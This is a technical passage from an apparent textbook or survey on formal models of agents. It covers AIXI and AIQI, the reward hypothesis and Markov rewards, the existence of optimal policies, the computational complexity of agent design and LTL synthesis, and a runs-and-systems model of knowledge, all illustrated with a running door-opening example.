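Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, applies the same procedure to the largest class of environments that a program could describe. Each percept includes a reward, and AIXI proceeds as follows:

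1. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis.
2. It gives each one a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.
3. After each percept, it multiplies every weight by the probability that the environment gave to that percept, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. For each available action, it calculates the expected total of future rewards in the mixture, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step.
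5. It performs the action with the highest total and returns to step 3.

The weights favour simple environments, but evidence can overcome them. If the program for the easy door were ten bits shorter than the program for the hard one, the easy door would start 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. Each failed first push doubles the odds of the hard door, because a first push fails with probability 0.8 on the hard door and 0.4 on the easy one. After failed first pushes at ten doors from the same manufacturer, the two hypotheses would be about equally likely.

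By construction, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when we average over all computable environments with these weights. Some researchers use this average as a measure of general intelligence. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the main obstacle is that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable. It describes algorithms that approximate AIXI as impractical, but takes them as a sign that scores on the measure can keep rising with more computation and data.

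An agent that does best on average can still fail in the environment it is actually in. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some choices of starting weights prevent AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour. In the door example, this could happen if most of the weight is on environments in which any push brings a lasting and terrible loss. The agent then waits, and because waiting gives it no evidence against those environments, it keeps waiting. Kim and Lee cite a related theorem by Lattimore and Hutter, which shows that for rewards between 0 and 1 and any ε below ¼, no deterministic agent is certain to end up within ε of the best achievable value in every environment.

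Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, avoids this limit by occasionally acting at random. It also has no model of the environment. AIXI predicts percepts and plans from them, whereas AIQI predicts its own return, the discounted sum of its rewards over the next H steps, for each action. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return. The return from an action is known only H steps later, so AIQI inserts past returns into its record at intervals of at least H steps and learns from those. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI ends up within any chosen distance of the best achievable value. They say it is the first agent without a model of the environment proved to do this in general reinforcement learning.

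The proof requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the correct distribution of its returns. This condition is demanding because that distribution depends on how AIQI uses those same hypotheses. A return depends on what the agent does later as well as on the environment, so a hypothesis about returns is partly about the agent itself. The agent's own choices then no longer cancel as they did when the hypotheses concerned only the door. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device for such self-referential predictions.

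AIXI maximises rewards, but a designer might want it to maximise some other utility of the history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) work out how to do this in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. This is difficult because some programs stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can filter them all out. For such a program, the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be interpreted as the agent's chance of death. In their example, an agent chooses at each step between a safe reward of 1 and a reward of 2 that carries a ½ chance of the interaction ending before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t are weighted by 2⁻ᵗ, so always choosing the safe reward is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3.

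Interpreting the missing probability as death raises the problem of the deliberately jammed door. Wyeth and Hutter mention earlier work on agents whose rewards are all negative, which seek death to stop the losses. They see no strong argument that missing probability coincides with a chance of death, and think it is just as natural to treat it as complete ignorance about what comes next. They then calculate expected utility with a Choquet integral, a kind of average for probabilities that do not add up in the usual way. For ordinary discounted rewards, the integral gives the standard value.

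### When preferences reduce to rewards

The door's utility is easy to express as rewards, with −0.1 for each action and +1 when the door opens. The reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, is the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be treated in this way, as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly which preferences it holds for. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem states that such preferences come from the expected value of some utility function exactly when they meet four conditions:

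- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

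In the door example, opening the door at the third action (utility 0.7) is exactly as good as a lottery in which the door opens at the first action (utility 0.9) with probability 9/11 and otherwise jams at the second (utility −0.2).

A utility function on histories also determines rewards, because the reward for a step is the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. But calculating this reward may require the entire history. In Tileworld, where utility is the share of holes filled, filling the next hole to appear adds 1/6 for an agent that has filled one hole out of two, but only 1/90 for an agent that has filled eight out of nine.

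For a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. If t is a single step and γ a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on t, then putting t in front of two lotteries must multiply the difference in value between them by γ. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when a utility function of this form represents them:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

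If γ is always 1, the utility is a plain sum of rewards. If it is a constant below 1, later rewards count for less. The door example has γ = 1, because an extra wait at the start lowers the utility by 0.1 whatever happens next.

Tileworld's utility, the share of holes filled, fails the fifth condition. Filling one hole out of one is better than filling three out of four, but if both runs begin with an extra missed hole, the shares become 1/2 and 3/5 and the order reverses. No Markov reward can represent this utility, although one could easily represent the number of holes filled. A designer who wants to use the share can add a scoreboard to what the agent observes, so that the latest step contains the information needed to compute the reward.

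*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) examines whether a Markov reward can express a desired behaviour. Suppose an agent visits two places and must push in one and wait in the other, but may choose which. If a Markov reward makes both of these policies optimal, then pushing and waiting are both optimal in each place, so pushing in both is optimal too, which the task forbids. The paper gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markov reward can express a given task and construct the reward if it can.

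Other goals fail the earlier conditions; a limit on risk, for example, breaks independence. Suppose the aim is to maximize the probability that the door opens while keeping the probability of a jam at or below 0.1. An oil can opens the door with probability 0.5 and never jams it. A crowbar opens it with probability 0.8 and jams it with probability 0.2. The oil can is better, because the crowbar breaks the limit. Now suppose that, with probability 0.5, somebody calls the agent away before it can use either tool, leaving the door closed. The crowbar then jams the door with probability 0.1, which is allowed, and opens it with probability 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the oil can, so the crowbar is now better. Bowling and colleagues show the same kind of reversal for decision problems that limit the expected total of a second reward.

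Whether this counts against the reward hypothesis depends on whether one thinks such goals are reasonable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that anyone who accepts the hypothesis can encode only goals whose values are all comparable and measurable on one scale. For example, a designer who has no view on how much safety an autonomous taxi should give up to arrive sooner must still choose an exchange rate between safety and speed.

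### When an optimal policy exists

A goal that no reward can express may still have an optimal policy. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) study interactions of a fixed finite length in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*. They call a policy optimal if no other policy leads to a better lottery over complete histories, starting from any history that some policy could reach.

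Complete and transitive preferences are not enough, as the limit on jams shows. Before the agent knows whether somebody will call it away, the best plan is to use the crowbar if it gets the chance. Once it has the chance, using the crowbar breaks the limit, so no policy is best at both moments. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove the same point with an example in which the agent should avoid an action unless the interaction is certain to begin in a particular way. This is never certain at the start, so the best plan at that point is to avoid the action, but once the interaction has begun that way, the agent should perform it.

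They show that one more condition, half of independence, rules out these conflicts. If A is at least as good as B, mixing the same third lottery into both must not reverse the order. The proof works backwards from the last step, as we did for the door. At each history the agent picks an action that is at least as good as the others, given what it will do later. Mixing these choices over the environment's possible responses cannot reverse the ranking, so the result is optimal and deterministic.

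This condition is weaker than the four that guarantee a utility function. Suppose an agent's first priority is to make the door as likely as possible to open, and it takes fewer actions on average only to break ties. The patient agent is optimal, since it always opens the door and needs 1.8 actions on average. Yet no reward expresses this goal, because the goal violates continuity. Any fixed penalty per action, however small, would justify accepting some tiny risk of failure to save an action, which the goal never allows. In another example from Colaço Carr and colleagues, the goal ranks every plan with any chance of an unacceptable event below every plan with none.

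They also state when an agent with limited memory can be optimal. If several histories of the same length look the same to the agent, one action must be optimal after all of them. At the door, C·push·C and C·wait·C look the same to a reactive agent, but it should wait after the first and push after the second, so no reactive policy is optimal, even with a clock. The timer agent, which pushes on odd-numbered steps, scores 0.82 from the start, but it would do the wrong thing after C·wait·C. It is therefore not optimal under the definition, even though it always pushes first and so never reaches that history.

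Another problem is that an interaction without a fixed end may have no optimal agent. Suppose that a door always opens at the first push, and that opening it at step n is worth 1 − 1/n. Waiting one more step is always better, but never opening the door is worth nothing, so agents can score as close to 1 as we like but none has the highest score. Discounting solves this. If the value at step n is multiplied by 0.9ⁿ, the best time to push is step 4. Majeed notes that with geometric discounting, which multiplies by a constant factor at each step, as here, an optimal policy always exists if the set of actions is finite. Wyeth and Hutter extend the guarantee to any continuous utility, which roughly means that a long enough beginning of a run nearly settles its value. The undiscounted utility in the door example is not continuous, because a run that begins with a million waits may still be worth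 almost 1 or nothing.

Averaging rewards over an endless run is another option, but Majeed warns that it permits laziness. If a door gives a reward of 1 at every step while it is open, an agent that opens it now has the same long-run average as one that waits a million steps first.

Bowling and Elelimy doubt that optimal policies are the right target for an agent that never stops learning, because an agent that has reached a fixed optimal policy has nothing left to learn. They also object to expected total reward as a measure, since estimating it requires restarting from the same situation many times or undoing the effects of past actions. We could check the figure of 0.82 by trying the patient agent on a thousand identical doors, but an agent in the real world cannot return to an earlier moment, so each history in effect puts it in a new environment. Bowling and Elelimy do accept rewards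 themselves. They assume that the agent's goal meets the five conditions for a Markov reward, and concede that comparisons between agents may still have to rely on expected discounted reward.

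## Planning: when an agent that succeeds at a task exists

The patient agent has the highest expected utility at the door, but because expected utility is an average, an agent can score well and still sometimes fail. Often a designer only wants to know whether any agent is guaranteed to complete a task and, if so, how it should act. To answer this, the designer needs only the sets of possible states that τ returns, without rewards or probabilities.

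### Tasks and success

A task specification Ψ (psi) assigns 1 to each run that succeeds and 0 to each run that fails. Leuştean describes the two most common kinds:

- An achievement task has a set G of goal states. A run succeeds if at least one goal state occurs in it.
- A maintenance task has a set B of bad states. A run succeeds if no bad state occurs in it.

In the door example, "open it" is an achievement task with G = {O}, and "never jam it" is a maintenance task with B = {J}. A designer can combine the two by asking for an agent that reaches O while avoiding J.

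The specification judges single runs, but an agent may have many. Leuştean therefore gives three definitions of success for an agent. The pessimistic definition requires every run to succeed, and the optimistic one requires at least one run to succeed. The probabilistic definition measures success by the probability that a run succeeds, so a designer could ask for, say, at least 0.95. If a first push opens the door with probability 0.6, the three agents compare as follows:

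| Task | Agent | Every run succeeds | Some run succeeds | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | Patient | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Open the door | Persistent | No | Yes | 0.6 |
| Open the door | Idle | No | No | 0 |
| Never jam it | Patient | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Never jam it | Persistent | No | Yes | 0.6 |
| Never jam it | Idle | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Researchers in planning call an agent a strong plan if it reaches the goal on every run, and a weak plan if it reaches the goal on at least one. The patient agent is a strong plan for opening the door, while the persistent agent is only a weak one. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic agent has exactly one run, so every weak plan is also strong. The plan can then be a list of actions, because the agent knows in advance what it will see.

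An agent that succeeds with probability 1 can still have an infinite run that fails, as with the coin-tossing agent that might get tails for ever. Planning researchers use the term "strong cyclic plan" for an agent that may return to earlier states but can always still reach the goal, such as one that keeps pushing a door that never jams and opens with probability 0.6 at each push. A maintenance task can also succeed on some run and yet have probability zero of success. If every push jams a door with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it closed, an agent that pushes for ever avoids a jam on exactly one run, and that run has probability zero.

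### Solving the door backwards

Leuştean suggests thinking of a task as a game against the environment. The agent wins an achievement task if it can force the environment into a goal state, and a maintenance task if it can avoid every bad state. The environment need not have intentions, but treating it as an opponent is a way to make sure that a plan works for every result τ allows.

We can solve such a game by starting from the goal and working backwards. In its Markov version, the door has the states fresh, strained, rested, open and jammed, and τ(x, a) depends only on the current state x and the action a. Let W be a set of states from which we already know that the agent can win. The agent can then also win from every state in

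Pre(W) = { x : for some action a, τ(x, a) is not empty and all its members are in W }

because it can perform a and be sure to land in W. We start with W = {open} and keep adding states until nothing changes.

| Round | State added | Action | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open | none | the goal |
| 1 | Rested | push | open |
| 2 | Strained | wait | rested |
| 3 | Fresh | push | open or strained |

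Fresh joins the set last because a first push may leave the door strained, so we must first know that the agent can win from strained. Jammed never joins because no action is possible in it. The round in which a state joins is the largest number of actions the agent could need from that state, which is three for a fresh door. The third column describes the patient agent.

To find weak plans instead, we add a state to W as soon as some action *might* lead from it into W. We then add rested and fresh in round 1 and strained in round 2, so each state's round number is the length of the shortest possible run to the goal, rather than the longest that might be needed.

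For a maintenance task, we start with all the states that are not bad and repeatedly delete any state unless the run ends there or some action leads only to states that still remain. At the usual door this deletes nothing, because the agent can always wait. But if the agent can only push, we first delete strained, because a push there jams the door, and then fresh, because a push there may lead to strained. Only rested and open are left, so no agent that starts at a fresh door can be sure of avoiding a jam. The backward method proves this in two steps, whereas trying agents one by one could never prove it if there were infinitely many.

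The method above requires the agent to know the current Markov state. If the door may start either fresh or strained, we have to apply the method to sets of states that the agent cannot tell apart. From {fresh, strained}, waiting leads to {fresh, rested}, and the method gives the earlier plan of waiting before every push, which takes at most four actions. The number of possible non-empty sets grows exponentially with the number of states that look alike, from seven for the three closed states here to more than a million for twenty states.

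### How hard the agent design problem is

The agent design problem takes a description of an environment and a task, and asks whether any agent succeeds at the task on every run. Researchers measure its difficulty by how the time or memory needed grows with the length of the description. Five classes of problem matter here, each of which contains the ones before it:

- NL: a program can solve the problem by making guesses, with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.
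- P: a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- NP: whenever the answer is yes, there is a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time.
- Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy: the question has the form "is there an x such that, for every y, a certain condition holds?", where x and y are short and the condition is easy to check.
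- PSPACE: a program can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and an efficient translation, called a reduction, turns every other problem in the class into it. Most researchers believe that the five classes are all different, but the only difference anyone has proved is that NL is smaller than PSPACE.

The table combines results from *The complexity of agent design problems* (Dunne and Wooldridge, 2006) with results from Laurence and colleagues for reactive agents, which choose each action from the current state alone.

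| Environment | Agents allowed | Limit on run length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-independent, deterministic | Any | Bounded | NL-complete |
| History-independent, non-deterministic | Any | Bounded | P-complete |
| History-dependent, deterministic | Any | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| History-dependent, deterministic | Reactive | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| History-dependent, non-deterministic | Reactive | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
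| History-dependent, non-deterministic | Any | Polynomial | PSPACE-complete |
| History-dependent, either kind | Any | None | Undecidable |

Achievement and maintenance tasks have the same complexity in every row except the last, where both are undecidable but in different ways. Combining them usually doesn't change the complexity. Laurence and colleagues report that, with a bound and history dependence, any Boolean combination of conditions of the form "this kind of state occurs" has the same complexity as a plain achievement task, if the combination is neither always true nor always false and each state counts towards at most one condition. Opening the door without jamming it is an example of such a combination.

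### Environments without history dependence

A deterministic, history-independent environment is a directed graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions. An agent that succeeds exists if some path leads from the initial state to a goal state. A nondeterministic algorithm can search for such a path by guessing each edge in turn. It stores only the current state and the number of steps so far, which takes logarithmic memory. Deciding whether a path exists is the standard NL-complete problem.

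If the environment is non-deterministic, the agent no longer controls every turn, and we need the backward method. It takes polynomial time, because every round adds at least one state or ends the search. To see why the problem is P-complete, consider a logical circuit such as "(a or b) and c", where a is false and b and c are true. We can turn it into an environment as follows:

1. Each gate and each input becomes a state, and the agent starts at the final gate, "and".
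2. At an "and" gate there is one action, which may lead to either of the gate's inputs.
3. At an "or" gate the agent chooses which input to go to.
4. The goal states are the inputs that are true.

From "and", the agent may land on c, which is a goal, or on the "or" gate, from which it can go to b. So it is certain to succeed, and the circuit's output is true. If c were false, the agent might land there and fail. In general, an agent that is certain to succeed exists exactly when the circuit's output is true, and evaluating circuits is a standard P-complete problem.

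*Complexity Results for Agent Design Problems* (2003), by Dunne, Laurence and Wooldridge, contains a misprint that swaps two results. It lists the problem as NL-complete for non-deterministic environments and P-complete for deterministic ones. A deterministic environment is a non-deterministic one in which every action has at most one result, so the deterministic case cannot be harder. The printed order could be correct only if NL and P were the same class. Dunne and Wooldridge give the correct results, which are P-complete for non-deterministic environments and NL-complete for deterministic ones.

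### When a run records a truth assignment

Laurence and colleagues prove that the deterministic case is hard using the same example that illustrates history dependence without chance. The agent sets variables one at a time, and reaches the success state ⊤ if its settings make a given formula true and the failure state ⊥ otherwise. With ⊤ as the goal, an agent that succeeds exists exactly when some setting of the variables makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

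With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible runs, or about 10³⁰, and no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case. But a successful run is easy to check by following its actions one by one to see whether they lead to ⊤, so the problem is in NP.

A Markov version of this environment would generally need a separate state for each combination of earlier values, and the number of combinations doubles with each added variable. History dependence alone does not make the problem hard, since the door environment can be made Markov with five states.

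*The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* (Stewart, 2003) shows how the complexity varies with the numbers of states and actions. Stewart proves NP-hardness using a deterministic environment with only two states, "not there yet" and "goal", and two actions. This settles a second inconsistency in the 2003 paper by Dunne, Laurence and Wooldridge, whose introduction and theorem contradict each other about deterministic, history-dependent environments. With a polynomial bound, this case is NP-complete, because Stewart's construction makes it NP-hard and a successful run is easy to check, which places it in NP.

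### When the agent and the environment take turns

For non-deterministic environments, Laurence and colleagues add a second set of variables, y₁ to yₙ. After the agent sets x₁, τ allows the next state to show y₁ as either true or false. The agent then sets x₂, the environment sets y₂, and so on. Finally, the agent performs the action "eval", and the environment moves to ⊤ or ⊥ depending on whether the formula is true.

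Suppose there are two variables of each kind and the formula is "x₂ has the same value as y₁". An agent that remembers the history can copy y₁ when it sets x₂, so it always succeeds. A reactive agent sees only the current state, which at that point shows only that x₂ is next. It must therefore give x₂ the same value whatever y₁ was, and it fails on any run in which y₁ had the other value.

With ∃ for "there is a value of" and ∀ for "for every value of", the conditions for success with formula φ are

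with full memory: ∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ φ

for a reactive agent: ∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₁ ∀y₂ φ

In the first line, x₂ may depend on y₁ because x₂ comes later. The standard PSPACE-complete problem is to decide whether a statement with many such alternations is true. In the second line, the agent in effect fixes all its choices before it sees any of the environment's. This leaves only one alternation, which is the form of a Σ₂ᵖ problem.

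Restricting the agent to reactive behaviour makes it easier to decide whether a suitable agent exists, because a reactive agent is short enough to write down and there are fewer kinds of behaviour to consider. The restriction also makes it more likely that no suitable agent exists. For example, no deterministic reactive agent succeeds at the door.

For any fixed k, designing a k-reactive agent, which sees its last k states and the actions between them, has the same complexity as designing a reactive one. In the example, an agent that sees its last two states can still see y₁ when it sets x₂, so it succeeds. But Laurence and colleagues can replace each state with k copies, with a meaningless filler action between one copy and the next. By the time the agent has to make a real choice, its last k states are all copies of the current one, and it can no longer see y₁. The same result holds for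 oblivious agents, which see only how many actions they have taken, if the designer sets a maximum number of actions in advance.

Without this maximum, oblivious agents can be harder to design even in a history-independent environment. A designer has to track the set of states the environment might be in after each action, and n states have 2ⁿ subsets. The problem is decidable because the number of subsets is finite, but Laurence and colleagues state that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether an oblivious agent can reach one kind of state while avoiding another.

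PSPACE is also enough for an agent with full memory. Stewart's algorithm explores the tree of all possible histories one branch at a time. At each of the agent's turns it guesses an action, and at each of the environment's turns it checks every possible result in order. Three states and two actions give 6²⁰ histories of exactly 20 actions, or about 3.7 quadrillion, but the algorithm needs to store only one at a time, along with a record of which results it has already checked.

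### How few states and actions are enough

Stewart's full classification applies to both achievement and maintenance tasks:

| States | Actions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any number | Trivial |
| 2 | 1 | P-complete |
| 2 | 2 or more | NP-complete |
| 3 or more | 1 | co-NP-complete |
| 3 or more | 2 or more | PSPACE-complete |

These environments may be non-deterministic, but with two states the problem is only NP-complete. The agent sees the same state until it reaches the goal, so it learns nothing useful along the way and its whole plan is a single list of actions. If the door could not jam, "push, wait, push" would be such a list.

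With one action, the agent has no choices, so the problem is to decide whether all its runs succeed. In a co-NP problem, a "no" answer has a short proof, which here is a run that fails. With three states and two actions, the agent has choices and can also learn from each new state. Stewart uses two of the states to signal "left" and "right" and the third as the goal, so each step adds one bit to the history, and τ can use these bits in any calculation.

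The door has three states and two actions. A designer can't tell from those numbers whether the door is easy to plan for, because that depends on the rules in τ. Planning for a door with a sufficiently complicated lock could be as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

The optimistic version of the problem is to decide whether an agent has at least one successful run. Stewart shows that it is NP-complete with at least two states and two actions, or at least three states and one action. A single successful run is enough to prove that the answer is yes, even if the agent could fail when the environment responds differently.

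Stewart concludes that most of these problems stay highly intractable even with very few states and actions, and that the heuristic methods that often solve NP-complete problems cannot solve the PSPACE-complete ones. The mathematics supports the first conclusion better than the second, because completeness describes the worst cases and ordinary planning problems can have far more structure. Propositional STRIPS planning, for example, is PSPACE-complete, yet planning programs solve many large instances of it.

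### Without a limit on the number of actions

If a run can be any length, no algorithm can solve the agent design problem for every history-dependent environment. The proof turns any computer program into an environment with one action, "wait", and two states, "running" and "halted". After n waits, τ simulates the first n steps of the program and returns "halted" if the program has stopped by then. An agent is certain to reach "halted" exactly when the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no single algorithm can correctly decide, for any given program, whether it stops.

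For an achievement task, a search can at least confirm that a successful agent exists when one does. It looks for an agent that always reaches the goal within one action, then within two, and so on. If some agent is certain to reach the goal, the search will find one, because that agent must always succeed within some fixed number of actions. If there were no such number, the agent would have arbitrarily long runs that had not reached the goal, and since each action has only finitely many possible results, it would also have an infinite run that never reaches it.

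This does not work for a maintenance task. If "halted" is the bad state, the agent succeeds exactly when the program never stops, and a simulation still running after a million steps may stop at the next one. Dunne and Wooldridge therefore classify achievement tasks as recursively enumerable, meaning that an algorithm can list all the cases where the answer is yes, and maintenance tasks as not recursively enumerable.

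Maintenance tasks usually concern long periods. A web crawler, for example, should never gain access to data it has no clearance for. As a compromise, Stewart suggests allowing runs of up to 2ᵇ actions, where b is the bound in the description, so b = 30 allows more than a billion actions. The problem is then decidable, but with three states and two actions it is complete for NEXPSPACE, the class of problems that a guessing program can solve with an exponential amount of memory. It certainly has no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas nobody has ruled out fast algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems.

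### How the description of the environment affects the results

All these results measure difficulty relative to the length of the environment's description, so they depend on how the environment is written down. A history-dependent τ is far too large to list as a table, so Stewart and Laurence and colleagues describe it by a program that computes the possible next states in polynomial time. Someone who wrote out the whole table, up to the maximum run length, could solve the game by working backwards, in time proportional to a small power of the table's size. The computation would take just as long as before, but it would count as polynomial because the input was already exponentially long.

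Describing τ by a program creates a difficulty because no algorithm can check whether an arbitrary program always runs in polynomial time. Stewart therefore adds a clock that stops the program when its time runs out. Laurence and colleagues likewise treat a state as impossible if the program has not accepted it in time. Stewart's results still hold if τ must run in linear time, so making τ faster does not help much. The paper leaves open whether stricter limits would make the problem easier.

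Stewart counts the bound on run length, b, as part of the size of the description, not the number of digits in b. If we counted digits, a bound of one million would add only seven to the size, and runs could again be exponentially long compared with the description. Laurence and colleagues normally set the bound to the number of states times the number of actions. With three states and two actions, runs would then stop after six actions, and a program could easily check all the possibilities. Stewart's result that three states and two actions are enough for PSPACE-completeness therefore depends on letting b grow independently of the number of states and actions.

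History-independent environments can also have short descriptions. STRIPS, a classic planning language, describes a state by listing which facts are true in it, and an action by the facts it requires, adds and deletes. With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible states. STRIPS actions are deterministic and history-independent. The table above lists planning in such environments as NL-complete, but Stewart cites Tom Bylander's proof that propositional STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete. The two results are consistent because the logarithm of 2ⁿ is n, so memory logarithmic in the number of states is polynomial in the number of facts.

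Descriptions can be shorter still if they contain variables. With ten objects, a single rule for "move x from y to z" stands for a thousand actions. *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) examines how the difficulty of planning depends on the form of such rules, and identifies conditions under which planning becomes undecidable. If the language has no function symbols and only finitely many objects, deciding whether a plan exists can take exponential memory when the rules are part of the input, but only polynomial memory when they are fixed in advance.

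The same choice arises when several agents act at once. With k agents and two actions each, an explicit table needs 2ᵏ entries for every state. *Modeling Concurrent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares explicit models with models that describe the system with a circuit, and gives upper and lower bounds for both. It argues that the circuit-based model deals adequately with problems endemic to the explicit one.

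Even when a successful agent exists, its program may be too long to store. Laurence and colleagues point out that the program may be exponentially longer than the description of the environment, because the agent may need a different action after each of exponentially many histories.

### Tasks in temporal logic

Some tasks depend on the order of events. Suppose that the agent must open the door, but only after it has waited at least once, perhaps to give people on the other side time to step back. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard language for such tasks. F p means that p is true now or at some later step, G p means that p is true at every step from now on, and p U q means that q eventually becomes true and p is true at every step until then. Opening the door is F open, and never jamming it is G not-jammed. The new task is

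F open and (not-open U wait)

No set of goal states among fresh, strained, rested, open and jammed can express this, because an open door looks the same whether or not the agent has waited. The solution is to add a monitor, a small automaton that follows the run and remembers what matters for the task. Here it only has to remember whether the agent has waited. The goal is then the pair "open, has waited", and we can work backwards as before:

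| Round | Pair added | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rested, has waited | push |
| 2 | Strained, has waited or not | wait |
| 3 | Fresh, has waited | push |
| 4 | Fresh, has not waited | wait |

The agent should start by waiting and then behave like the patient agent, which takes at most four actions. Pushing first could open the door too early.

According to Stewart, the PSPACE result for bounded runs extends to tasks in any sensible temporal logic, including LTL. The paper gives no detailed proof, but the result holds for LTL because the algorithm already stores one complete run at a time, and checking whether that run satisfies a formula takes little extra work.

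Temporal tasks can be much harder without a bound. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner's *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989) studies reactive synthesis, where every infinite run must satisfy an LTL formula. Deciding whether a suitable system exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. This is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 18 quintillion for n = 6.

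The monitor is one source of this growth. To check the condition "the lamp was on at the twentieth reading from the end", a non-deterministic automaton needs only about twenty states, because it can guess when that reading has arrived and then count. A deterministic monitor has to keep track of the last twenty readings, since it cannot guess and the run might end at any moment. This takes 2²⁰ states, or about a million. For LTL in general, the non-deterministic automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and making it deterministic can add a second exponential.

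In synthesis, the environment can supply any input at any time unless the formula rules it out. To synthesise an agent for the door, a designer would have to include the door's rules as an assumption, as in "if the door follows these rules, it eventually opens". If the assumption is too weak, there may be no agent that can guarantee the task. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) looks for an assumption that is just strong enough for an agent to guarantee the task. The assumption should restrict only the environment, because an agent that could make it false would satisfy the whole formula without opening the door.

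Many tasks are supposed to end, so it is more natural to interpret their formulas over finite runs. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi analysed this version, known as LTLf synthesis, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (2015). The problem is still 2EXPTIME-complete, but the algorithm is simpler. Monitors for infinite runs need complicated rules about which states recur for ever, whereas a monitor for finite runs is an ordinary finite automaton that accepts or rejects when the run stops. The remaining game is to reach an accepting state, which the backward method solves, so almost all the difficulty is in building the monitor.

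Recent work tries to avoid building the whole monitor. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* constructs the monitor's states only as the search for a strategy reaches them, so it may find an answer before building most of the monitor. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* is designed for tasks in which the agent must meet many smaller requirements. It solves a game for each requirement and combines the results as it goes. If no agent can meet one of the requirements, or some of them together, the method can stop before dealing with the rest. Both methods are still doubly exponential in the worst case.

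## What an agent knows at a point in a run

A plan for the door is useful only if the agent can tell when to push and when to wait. This depends on the information the agent has at that moment, so researchers who study knowledge use a version of the model that keeps this information separate from the rest of the world. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) presents this version for any number of agents, such as poker players, robots or computers in a network.

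### Runs and systems

At every moment each agent is in a local state, which contains all the information the agent has access to. A poker player's local state might include her cards, the bets so far and what she has learned about how the others play. Everything else that matters belongs to the environment's state. A global state lists the environment's state sₑ and the local states of the n agents:

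(sₑ, s₁, …, sₙ)

A run r is a function from the times 0, 1, 2, … to global states. At time m the global state is r(m), and agent i's local state is rᵢ(m). A point (r, m) is a pair of a run r and a time m. A system is a non-empty set of runs, normally all the runs that could occur.

The times come from a clock outside the system, and the agents may be unable to read the clock. The modeller decides what counts as a tick (in poker, perhaps each bet or discard) and which parts of the system are agents and which belong to the environment. Fagin and colleagues note that in a computer network, a buffer that stores undelivered messages can be modelled as an agent or as part of the environment.

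To translate an alternating run, the modeller puts its first state at time 0, its second at time 1, and so on, and adds the agent's local state at each time. The action aₘ happens between times m and m + 1, and is lost from the new run unless some state records it. If the environment's only states were closed, open and jammed, C·push·C and C·wait·C would both become C, C. The modeller can avoid this by recording actions in the environment's state, or by using the Markov states of the door, where a latch that goes from fresh to strained shows that a push failed and one that stays fresh shows that the agent waited. If the alternating run ends, the new run repeats the final global state for ever.

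For the door, let the local state at time m be what the agent has after it has looked at the door and updated its memory, just before it acts. The door then goes through these states:

- with the persistent agent: fresh, open, open, … or fresh, strained, jammed, jammed, …
- with the two-mode agent: fresh, open, open, … or fresh, strained, rested, open, open, …
- with the idle agent: fresh for ever

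### The definition of knowledge

Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same at both. The agent knows a statement φ (phi) at a point if φ is true at every point of the system that it cannot distinguish from that one. In symbols, Kᵢφ is true at (r, m) exactly when

φ is true at every point (r′, m′) of the system with r′ᵢ(m′) = rᵢ(m)

The other points may lie in different runs or at different times. This definition does not weight the possibilities as a belief state would, so an agent does not know a statement if it is false at even one of these points, however unlikely that point is.

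| Agent | Local state | Latch at the points with this local state | What the agent knows about the latch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent, no memory or clock | C | Fresh at time 0, strained at time 1 | It is not rested |
| Persistent, with a clock | C, time 1 | Strained | It is strained |
| Two-mode, in push mode | C, push | Fresh at time 0, rested at time 2 | It is not strained |
| Two-mode, in wait mode | C, wait | Strained at time 1 | It is strained |
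| Idle, no memory or clock | C | Fresh at every time | It is fresh |

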